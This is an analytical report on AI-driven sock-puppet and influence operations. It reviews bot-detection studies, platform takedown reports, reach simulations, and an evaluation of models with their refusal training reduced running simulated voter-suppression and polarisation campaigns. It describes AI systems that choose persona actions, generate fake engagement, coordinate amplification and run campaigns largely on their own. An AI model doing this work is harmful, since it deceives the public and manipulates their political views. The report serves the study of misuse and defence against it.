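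Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether such instructions are hard to write and whether they work only in English. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that human players received and had it write its own persona instructions. They then ran the game in Finnish, which gives models much less text to learn from and has a wide gap between formal and everyday language. They predicted that judges would spot the model.

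Thirty-six judges each put at least three questions to a person and the model. In their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers' score subtracts wrong verdicts from right ones and divides by the total:

(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03.

A perfect judge would score 1, and guessing would give about 0. With so few games, the true score could plausibly be as high as 0.36, which would mean judges were right about twice as often as wrong. The design also helped the model. Both answers appeared on screen together, which hid any difference in speed, and the model had instructions to match the length of the human's answer.

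When judges relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they scored −0.35, which is worse than guessing. Many treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, so readers who learned to recognise bots by their stiff prose may need to stop relying on that cue. Judges did better when they looked for memories, feelings and tastes (0.14) or relied on what they knew about language models (0.29), although they did the latter in only 24 of 178 rounds.

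Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers. The model's answers had the right facts and slang, but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. A persona with a trade or a dangerous hobby might have the same weakness, at least with readers who share that trade or hobby.

People do better in some settings. In *Human or Not?*, an online game with more than 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. In Di Maio and colleagues' experiment, 17 people joined three-minute group chats with bots that ran on small open-weight models. The people's accuracy was 72%, but only half of the participants they called human were human. If the 72% refers to judgements of individual participants, a judge who called everyone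 a bot might have done about as well.

Children can quickly learn to ask questions that test whether a chat participant is an AI. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils tried to identify AI agents in a live chat over two days. One pupil asked what colour the wall was and another asked for a full surname, because the agents had not been given this information. A third asked how many people were in the chat. The AI counted six, though the pupils knew only three participants were human. Random messages fell from 37.7% of the total on the first day to 9% on the second, as the pupils tested the agents more deliberately.

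The question about the wall works because the pupils are in the same room. Strangers on Facebook are not, but members of a town's group could ask about something local, such as last night's power cut. A model with no access to local news would have to guess or change the subject, as would a real member who was away that night.

### Bots and people in the same discussion

The judge in a Turing test focuses on one or two partners, whereas social media users meet many accounts and may never speak to most of them. Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) came closer to this setting in *LLMs Among Us*. They created ten personas and ran each on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude, making 30 bots that discussed politics with 36 people on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to X. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but not how many. Each of the three rounds lasted four days, according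 to Wampler (2024), and afterwards the participants said which accounts they thought were bots and were right only 42% of the time.

That is worse than chance, which suggests that something was misleading them. One possible reason is that the researchers had also given the human participants personas to act out, written in the same way as the bots' instructions, so a real person who stuck closely to the part may well have sounded artificial. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary users, who aren't playing a part. The choice of persona also affected people's judgements much more than the choice of model did.

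Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues then showed threads from this experiment to 1,095 people who had not taken part. Each person read two threads, each with an opening post and five replies, and selected the replies they thought were from bots. They too were right 42% of the time, which suggests that taking part in the discussion gave the original participants no advantage. The second group read posts by the same bots and the same people in character, so their result doesn't independently confirm how hard bots are to spot.

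*The Collective Turing Test* avoided the acting problem by comparing reconstructed Reddit threads with real discussions. Participants failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, and longer threads were no easier to judge. This test comes closest to the situation of someone who reads a discussion without joining it, though participants again knew that some of what they read might be artificial.

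### Impersonating someone the judge knows

A persona that copies a real person faces a harder test if it talks to that person's friends. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 of the author's friends and colleagues act as judges. In ten games, the judge chatted with the system and with another friend imitating the author, and the system was picked as the real author in seven. In 20 other games, the judge chatted with the system and the author, and the author was picked in 13. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the study cannot show whether the system was a better mimic than a friend, or whether the judges could tell it from the author.

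Most sock puppets have an easier task because they talk to strangers, and an invented persona has no old friends who could notice that something is wrong. The *Individual Turing Test*, a study cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, found that imitations of one person did much better with strangers than with acquaintances.

Speech still seems harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. A suspicious user could therefore ask for a call, which is a sensible but unreliable precaution because the operator can put a human on the line. Former workers in romance-scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that brief video calls using face-swapping software were routine there.

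### People who are not looking for a bot

Unlike all these judges, most people who meet a sock puppet have not been asked to look for one. Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment comes closest to a private conversation with an unsuspecting user. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people, each for at least 15 minutes a day, as part of a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person trained in scammers' methods, and the other was the AI agent.

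The volunteers trusted the agent more, and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them, compared with 18% for the human partners. One participant called the agent "a very good listener". When the researchers explained that one of the partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it.

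The last result shows that the volunteers had enough clues to identify the agent, but most used them only after someone told them there was something to find. Their task was also easier than the one users face in practice. They had only two candidates and knew that exactly one was an AI, while a person with 300 online acquaintances doesn't know how many of them, if any, are AIs.

The comparison with human partners is less certain. These partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work, so they may have been less attentive than professional scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps. The difference in compliance was about six people, and ten of the 32 who enrolled had dropped out. Perhaps more importantly, the researchers had assured the volunteers that both partners were people. Facebook users get no such assurance about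 a stranger, although a friendly profile with a face and a work history may be about as convincing.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) suggests that people rarely suspect AI even when they use it themselves. Recipients who heard nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions of a sender from AI-written messages as from human-written ones. Those told that the sender might have used AI still judged the sender too generously. In the same sample, 46% said they had used such tools for their own messages in the previous two weeks. Recipients were judging what a sender was like, not whether the sender existed, so the study supports only the narrower claim that fluent, pleasant prose does not make people suspicious by itself.

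Neither experiment took place in a public thread, where other users can voice suspicions and check an account's old posts. The covert University of Zurich study did involve unsuspecting Reddit users, but its main purpose was to measure persuasion.

Warning people to be more suspicious would help some of them, but it would also lead to more false accusations. In an earlier test by Jones and Bergen, judges thought GPT-4 was human in 49.7% of conversations when it was given its best instructions. They thought real people were human in only 66%, so they mistook a real person for a machine about a third of the time.

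## How fake accounts gain an audience

An account's output is how much it posts, its reach is the number of real people who see those posts, and its influence is how far the posts change what people think or do. Language models have made it easy to post a lot, but even a fluent, consistent and well-informed persona may reach nobody if it has no followers. Posts that reach many people may still have no influence, because readers can ignore them or disagree with them.

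OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a well-resourced Chinese campaign that had very little reach. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan attacks on Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a progress report, so the campaign had evidently gone ahead anyway. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. When OpenAI looked for the campaign online, it found a YouTube channel whose videos had no more than four views each. The most popular meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some posts, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

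Researchers outside the platforms rarely know how many people see an account's posts. Some sites display view counts, but published investigations usually give the number of followers or a post's likes, shares and comments. Followers don't see every post, and people who don't follow an account may still see its posts. Some of the followers and likes may also come from other fake accounts.

### Borrowing an audience

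A new account has no followers, so its operator's easiest option is to post where people are already reading, such as in replies to a popular account. This is of limited use if those readers came for something else. In one case reported by OpenAI, operators defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. After Rolling Stone Argentina published an unflattering article about him, they attacked the magazine in comments under its Facebook and Instagram posts about music. One reply to these comments read "eh????".

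Some scammers have chosen their conversations more carefully. One group that OpenAI had exposed earlier looked for American men in their 40s who worked in medicine and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.

Groups offer a similar shortcut, because members can see a post without following the account that wrote it. Members also share a town, cause or hobby, so the operator doesn't have to search for the right people. The Iranian personas who posed as nurses and activists in Africa used local activist groups this way. According to Meta, an Israeli network targeted New York's mayoral campaign with a small cluster of bots that posted in local Facebook groups.

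A repost from a popular account can bring in far more readers than a reply, and the popular user doesn't have to be part of the operation. *Online Influence Campaigns*, a 2025 review of manipulation tactics, describes how campaigns exploit influential people who share misleading material without knowing whether it is true. Operators may also ask for help directly. The progress report on the Takaichi campaign claimed that the operation had approached Japanese influencers for support, but did not name them.

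A fake persona can also gain an audience by getting articles accepted by news sites, which gives it their readers and some of their credibility. OpenAI found a Russian operation that had about 3,000 followers on one Facebook Page and almost none on three others. It had more success with "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a political analyst with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found this name on 53 online articles, many of them on African news sites, but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. The author's photo also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

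Operators with more time or money can build an audience of their own. Meta removed a network based in France and Spain that first ran patriotic advertisements with no political message. Once real people had followed its Pages, the operators began posting about politics, including attacks on Ukraine and praise for military cooperation between Russia and the Sahel. Many followers may not have noticed the change of subject. About 184,200 accounts followed the 24 Pages, and the operators spent around $21,400 on advertising. Meta thinks the freelancers who ran the network were probably working for Russian clients.

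### Making an account look popular

Fake accounts can also boost one another by commenting on each other's posts. Most large platforms use a ranking system, software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. These systems generally use engagement as a sign of interest, so a burst of fake comments may get a post shown to more users. Real users who see the comments may conclude that the post is worth reading or sharing. If the comments all support the same view, they can create synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree.

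An amplifier account is a fake account that likes, shares or comments on posts to make another account look popular. It needs a less detailed biography than a persona that holds conversations, since few people check the profile of someone who liked a post. With a language model, even these simple accounts can leave comments specific to each post.

Operators were faking popularity before they used AI to generate text. According to Stanford's *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*, Meta removed 49 networks for inauthentic behaviour during the 2020 American elections, and their methods included misleading users and platforms about how popular content was. By 2023, operators were combining fake popularity with generated text in fox8, a network of over a thousand bots that Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) connects with cryptocurrency scams. Operators can also buy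 likes and followers from commercial sellers, often cheaply.

Two networks that Meta removed in late 2025 and early 2026 show how operators divide the work. The larger was an Israeli influence-for-hire business that probably had several clients. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations, civic groups and political activists. The operators also ran clusters of automated accounts that used a commercial AI service to generate comments relevant to each post. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child", presumably because the small accounts supported the main ones. They used it to spread different messages in several countries, such as criticism of candidates in France's 2026 municipal elections and anti-government posts in Angola.

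The Iranian network divided its accounts into what Meta calls "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators were the elaborate personas, including the invented political scientist and cartoonist. They reshared posts from well-known pro-Palestinian users, added their own captions and tagged those users, probably hoping for a repost. The amplifiers then liked and commented on the creators' posts.

| | Israeli network | Iranian network |
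|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 215 | 8 |
| Facebook Pages | 4 | 2 |
| Instagram accounts | 1,044 | 294 |
| Accounts that followed the Pages | about 32,500 | about 15 |
| Accounts that followed the Instagram accounts | about 248,000 | about 41,000 |
| Advertising | about $100 | none |

The Iranian network had 41,000 Instagram followers, but Meta reports that the network achieved "negligible engagement from authentic communities" and that Meta stopped it before it had built an authentic audience. Meta therefore doesn't seem to have regarded most of those followers as real, interested readers.

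Only a few of these followers can have been the network's own accounts. Meta counts the accounts that followed at least one member of the network, so even if all 294 Instagram accounts followed one another, they would add no more than 294 to the total. The rest came from outside the network and may have included bought followers, other people's bots, and real users who followed back out of politeness and then ignored the accounts. Meta doesn't break down the followers of either network. Nor does it say how many real people engaged with the Israeli accounts, so their 248,000 followers are weak evidence that the Mother-Child arrangement worked.

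These are also only the cases that Meta found, and a network that attracts many real readers but is harder to trace might never appear in a report. The Iranian network was still young when Meta removed it. Its operators soon returned, but they put little work into the new personas and wrote almost only comments, which suggests that they were again relying on other people's audiences.

### How many people a network can reach

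An operator with many small accounts might hope to reach a large part of a population without making any one account famous. Suppose there are 1,000 fake accounts, and a random 0.1% of a platform's users follow each one. The chance that a particular user does not follow a particular account is 0.999. If every choice is independent, the chance that the user follows none of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The share who follow at least one is therefore

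1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

About 63% of users would follow at least one fake account. There are as many follows as users, so users follow one fake account on average, but some follow two or three and 37% follow none.

In practice, the choices are not independent. Someone who follows one angry account about immigration is more likely to follow another, and the platform may recommend it. Suppose that all the followers come from the same tenth of users. Each account keeps the same number of followers, which is 1% of that group. Nearly everyone in the group follows at least one account, and the average member follows ten, but nobody outside it follows any. The network's coverage therefore falls from 63% of users to 10%.

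The assumption of 0.1% is also generous. On a platform with 100 million users, it would mean 100,000 followers for each account. The Israeli network had slightly more than 1,000 accounts on Instagram, a much larger platform, with about 248,000 followers in total.

The number of people who follow fake accounts can overstate or understate how many people see what the accounts post. A follower may miss every post, while someone who follows none of the accounts may see their comments in a group or under a celebrity's photo.

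### Infiltration and flooding in a simulation

It would be unethical to release hundreds of fake accounts on a real community to measure how far their posts travel, so Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulation in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*. They focused particularly on infiltration, the degree to which real users follow or are connected to fake accounts. In their model, this is the probability that a given real user follows a given fake account, like the 0.1% in the example above.

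They started with 10,006 Twitter accounts from 2017 and about 1.8 million follower links between them, then added roughly 500 fake accounts. Each simulated user has a feed of the 15 most recent messages from the accounts they follow. At each step, a user either posts something new or reshares a message from the feed. The probability of choosing a particular message is

(appeal × engagement × recency) ÷ (the sum of that product for all messages in the feed).

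Engagement here is the number of times accounts the user follows have shared the message. If those accounts have shared one message four times and another once, and the messages are otherwise alike, the user is four times as likely to pick the first.

The researchers gave each real message a quality score and each fake one a score of zero, then measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds. They compared it with the same network without fake accounts:

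| Tactic | Average quality compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|
| Infiltration of 10% | less than half |
| Flooding, with fake messages shared 64 times | less than 70% |
| Fake messages with the highest possible appeal | about 70% |
| All three together | about 30% |

These scores also indicate how far fake messages spread. In the model, all fake messages score zero, and quality has no effect on whether users share a message. So when average quality falls to half its original level, roughly half the messages in the average feed began with fake accounts.

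Truong and colleagues concluded that infiltration was the most harmful tactic, and that fake accounts can do great damage by persuading only a small fraction of a community to follow them. The fraction is small for each account, but at 10% infiltration the average user follows 50 of the 500 fake accounts, alongside about 180 real ones. None of the networks in Meta's reports is known to have come close to that level. The tests of flooding and appeal used 1% infiltration, or about five fake accounts per user. The comparison between tactics therefore depends partly on the levels the researchers chose, and flooding looks fairly powerful for an operator who has won only a few followers.

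The researchers also tested whether fake accounts do more harm by targeting popular users. They kept the average number of followers per fake account the same but made users with large followings more likely to follow the fake accounts. Surprisingly, this did less harm than recruiting followers at random. Fake messages filled the popular users' feeds and competed with one another for the same few reshares, while most other users saw fewer of them. Targeting people with one political leaning had a similar effect, because the messages circulated within that group.

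This result applies to operators who want to reach a whole network, but some may want to reach only a single city or party. The model also doesn't cover operators who persuade a celebrity to repost one chosen message, which is what the Iranian creators seem to have wanted.

The simulation can count both views and reshares, whereas outsiders can seldom count views on real platforms. Messages generally had about ten times as many views as reshares, but views grew more slowly than reshares as a message spread. Among messages with between 10 and 1,000 reshares, those with ten times as many reshares had about 6.3 times as many views if they came from a fake account and 3.6 times as many if they came from a real one. A likely reason for the slowdown is that later reshares often reach people who have already seen the message. The slowdown may have been smaller for fake accounts because the model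 distributed their followers at random.

In the model, users cannot search or block anyone, and they see only messages from accounts they follow. Many real feeds now include recommended posts from strangers, which the researchers warn could change how well each tactic works. This limitation matters for networks like the Israeli one, whose fake comments were meant to win such recommendations.

### Agents that learn to boost one another

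The fake accounts in that simulation followed fixed rules. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accounts run by language models would work out how to amplify one another. The team, led from the University of Southern California (USC), built a small imitation of X with 50 agents. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election. Half of the ordinary users were sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half were opposed.

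The researchers varied how much the operators knew. In the simplest version, each operator knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In another, the operators also knew their teammates' names. In the most organised version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics. A separate agent then turned the proposals into a shared plan. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds.

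| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reshares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Reshares per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post by ordinary agents | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the chain of reshares and comments | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Giving the agents a list of their teammates was enough to produce most of the coordination. Without being told how to cooperate, they began to reshare their teammates' posts and repeat messages that had done well. One agent explained that another retweet "could help increase its visibility and reach a wider audience". Someone running fake accounts on a real platform might therefore need to do little more than state a goal and supply a list of the accounts.

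The effect on the audience was smaller. Ordinary agents reshared the operators' posts about 59% more often with shared planning than with the goal alone, but they commented no more often. The three versions did not differ significantly in how evenly engagement was spread among ordinary agents. Sympathetic agents took up the hashtag much sooner than opponents did, and over 80% of the sympathetic agents used it after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts that contained it.

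A network of only ten operators had little room to become denser, so larger groups might behave differently. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later expanded the simulation to 500 agents and found consistent results.

More agents cannot solve the main problem, which is that the audience was simulated too. The same model, Meta's Llama 3.3, played both the operators and the ordinary users. It may respond more favorably to its own writing than people would, and when models play survey respondents, their answers tend to vary less than real people's. The ordinary agents were also there to discuss politics, with no jobs or unrelated posts to distract them, and no moderator removed the operators. The experiment is good evidence that agents can coordinate, since real agents did so, but it cannot show how many people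 would see their posts on a real platform or whether those people would care. Ballon notes that Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, also stressed that it was only a simulation.

Much like the simulated team, the Iranian network had creators, amplifiers and a shared message, but real users mostly ignored it.

### Who posts matters more than who wrote it

A Russian operation provided something close to a natural experiment on how an account's following affects the reach of its posts. According to OpenAI, the operation had links to Rybar, a pro-Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of the operation's users generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, from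 an account with 827 followers, had 57.

All six tweets came from the same model and prompt, so AI authorship cannot explain the difference. OpenAI concluded that the posting account's popularity was probably responsible, and it reached a similar conclusion about the other operations in its report. The case doesn't show that AI-written posts do as well as human ones, because it included no human-written tweets for comparison.

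Follower counts may not fully explain the difference in views either. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. Six tweets are too few to show whether X's ranking system gave the larger account an additional advantage or its tweet was simply better.

This finding is compatible with the simulation in which targeting popular users backfired. In the simulation, popular users were more likely to follow the fake accounts but still chose what to reshare, whereas in this operation a popular account posted the operation's message itself. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the six accounts, or how closely the accounts' owners were involved with Rybar.

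A language model can write an account's posts, but it cannot supply followers. Some operators try to save time by taking over an existing account or Page. One of the Facebook Pages in the Godsin operation, "Kenya Watchtower", was previously named "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from someone else. Any followers who came with the Page had followed it for different content.

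## How much of an operation runs without people

Operators differ widely in how much of an influence operation they give to software. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that AI agents had run whole campaigns with very little human help. Such a campaign might need a handful of people. Three months earlier, OpenAI had described Chinese operators, probably members of a company's social media team, who used ChatGPT to produce a batch of comments or a cartoon and did most other things themselves.

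### Six tasks and five levels of automation

Running sock puppets involves at least six tasks: opening accounts, inventing personas, writing, choosing when each account should act, coordinating the accounts, and reviewing the results to decide what to try next. A task is automated if software can finish it without someone stepping in each time. An employee who asks a chatbot for ten comments, picks six and pastes them into X has automated most of the writing but none of the other tasks.

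| Level | What software does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | None of the six tasks | Everything | The Internet Research Agency in 2016 |
| Assisted | Drafts personas or posts when someone asks | Open accounts, post, coordinate and review | "Data Center Bandwagon", a Chinese operation |
| Scripted | Opens accounts, writes or posts in bulk under fixed rules | Write the rules and decide when to change them | The Russian bot farm of 2024 |
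| Delegated | Also chooses when and how each account acts | Supply accounts, set aims and review results | The influence service that ran on Claude |
| End-to-end | All six tasks | Choose the goal and pay for it | The Iranian and Chinese campaigns in the Times, if officials are right |

Few operations fit one level exactly, because operators automate some tasks before others. OpenAI found a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, in which an AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service and sent interested men to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages, and a "mentor" pressed the men to pay for one "task" after another. The scammers automated the first contact, when most conversations presumably come to nothing, and kept people for the stage when the men paid.

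More automation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this point about hacking, where people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins the company investigated. Automation mainly makes it easier to add another target or another account.

### Staff with a chatbot

Most of the influence operations OpenAI exposed in 2026 seem to have been at the assisted level. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users the company had banned. One, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as ordinary Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and images that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts on X then posted the results with links to genuine news stories. The users also asked for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions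 on several platforms. If they got the code working, the operation was partly scripted, but people often ask chatbots for code they never run.

OpenAI thought that these users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its published evidence includes prompts in Simplified Chinese, the use of VPNs (which hide a user's location), and work reports that the users uploaded or asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI did not name the company, so outsiders can't check the link. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centres, so it was not a neutral observer of this campaign.

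Users in the "Tech and Tariffs" group requested short comments in bulk, along with cartoons of President Trump. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

The campaign against Sanae Takaichi was part of a wider effort that the ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, called "cyber special operations". One of the user's status reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user said the teams used AI to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write posts, and had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Even with this help, each staff member apparently handled very roughly ten accounts, about as many as the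 American military expected of its personnel in 2011.

OpenAI compared the user's reports with public posts. It found a rare Japanese hashtag from one report on several platforms, often on accounts created in late October 2025, when the campaign began. The user also described a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage, a network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. These matches suggest that the user had inside knowledge. The staffing figures are less certain, because someone who writes reports for superiors has a reason to exaggerate.

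Software did even less in "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform, apparently through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

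The centre also had real employees. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited people in Latin America who did research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. A persona that an AI system could easily have invented managed these writers, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work.

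The other case, "Bogus Bylines", was an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists and posted comments in bulk. An editor usually has to accept an article before it appears, so outsiders unknowingly did some of this operation's work too. OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts in the two cases to Russia and Iran.

Several of these operators used AI for office work. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) had already reported that China-linked groups used it to collect data and draft internal reports as well as to write propaganda. When AI only polishes a report, a person still has to decide what worked. Anthropic found something closer to automated review in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator had Claude score articles by the operation's staff and recommend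 which staff to keep or dismiss. The operator still needed the staff but had handed part of a manager's job to Claude.

### Scripts and bot farms

In a scripted operation, people write the rules and software does large amounts of work by following them. In July 2024, the US Justice Department exposed an early AI-assisted example, a Russian bot farm with nearly 1,000 accounts on X. It attributed the bot farm to people at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service. According to the department, the operators used AI software to invent profiles, many of them supposedly American, and then used the profiles to promote Russian government messages.

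According to Nepal Page's *From Iran and Russia, the disinformation is now. The target is America*, the operators controlled internet domains from an American provider, which let them create their own email addresses and register hundreds of accounts. Shared domains can also help investigators link accounts to one another. Unlike most researchers, the department could also obtain warrants to search the accounts.

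One person can run a scripted operation. Anthropic traced one to a single operator in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, whose program sent Claude requests in fixed batches, each for 15 headlines, three false news stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The material was meant for livestreams to rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic could describe the program in detail because the requests went through the company's own systems. It found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

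Anthropic attributed a much larger system to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Claude wrote or rewrote articles in a fixed format so software could publish them on about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites posted almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. Shared hosting helped Anthropic connect the sites to one operator, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the articles.

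A model can also automate an operation by writing ordinary software for it, parts of which can then keep running without the model. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. Users could choose how many artificial views a politician's account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on behalf of the prime minister. The dashboards recorded millions of views or likes for one official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

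It is harder to tell how much of the Chinese company GoLaxy's work runs without people. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University first described its documents in a New York Times guest essay in 2025. Researchers said GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and spread content on social media through a system called "GoPro" (Defense One, 2025). The Diplomat also mentions profiles of American lawmakers.

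A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. The researchers said the documents showed that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, party and military figures, although there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. GoLaxy clearly wanted to automate data collection and the spread of propaganda. To tell whether its system was scripted or delegated, an outsider would need to know how often employees chose the targets or approved the posts. Activity logs from live accounts would be better evidence of this than a description of the product.

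### Agents that choose and act

The influence service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had reached the delegated level, because Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The campaigns in the Times story went further, if its sources are right. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics and current events. US officials said this was one of the first times agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

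*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a fuller version of the story, gives the most detail about the Iranian campaign. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. They were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, some of whom may have been fake.

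The officials said that the Chinese and Iranian campaigns had state backing, and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. They spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter publicly, so readers cannot check their evidence as they can the hashtags and websites in OpenAI's reports. Their account has some support from Meta, which wrote in August 2026 that AI was now part of automated systems that could produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". The officials also called the campaigns crude, which they would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to alarm people.

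Former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group founded IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, in Tel Aviv in 2023. According to The Jerusalem Post, co-founder Maor Sellek denied that IntelEye ran influence campaigns and described its work with DeepSeek as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and given agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success.

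A US security official had told the Times that the agents themselves created thousands of accounts. If IntelEye bought the accounts instead, other people had already done the first task, and the operation counts as delegated rather than end-to-end. According to Sellek's figures, nine out of ten bought accounts were useless.

The official said that the accounts had posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's national election. Posting on both sides could have been a test or an attempt to inflame an argument, so we can't tell from the posts what IntelEye was trying to do. IntelEye was not necessarily the Israeli influence-for-hire business behind the "Mother-Child" accounts. Meta had removed that network by early 2026, and the Times dates IntelEye's campaign to the summer.

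### What models can do and what they agree to do

A model that refuses to run an influence campaign may still be able to run one. In 2026 Anthropic tested both the willingness and the ability of Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, the models worked as agents on simulated social media platforms, where they had to deal with moderation and opposition from other users.

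In one scenario, the agent had to use fake grassroots activity to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between groups within a country and inflame them with messages tailored to each group. The testers measured how many of 70 success criteria the agent met. To find out what the models could do, they used versions with less training to refuse harmful requests:

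| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression | 41.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Domestic polarisation | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

The ordinary version of Mythos Preview, with all its safety training, refused both tasks from the start and scored close to zero.

The top score, 59.5%, means that Mythos Preview met about 42 of the 70 criteria on average. It is not a success rate for campaigns, because an agent could meet many criteria and still fail at something essential, such as keeping its accounts. Anthropic concluded that the model needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It could not effectively manage personas and networks or coordinate content delivery by itself, and outside evaluators agreed. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

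This conclusion seems to conflict with the Times story, in which agents on open-weight models handled every stage of a campaign. Both can be true if the agents handled some stages badly, as the officials' word "crude" suggests. An agent can open an account that a platform closes the next day, or post a message that nobody reads. Operators can also write software to make up for a model's weaknesses, so that it doesn't have to devise the whole operation itself. The influence service on Claude, for example, stored its personas in structured records, so the model did not have to remember them. In the USC simulation, agents began to amplify one another once they had a list of their teammates.

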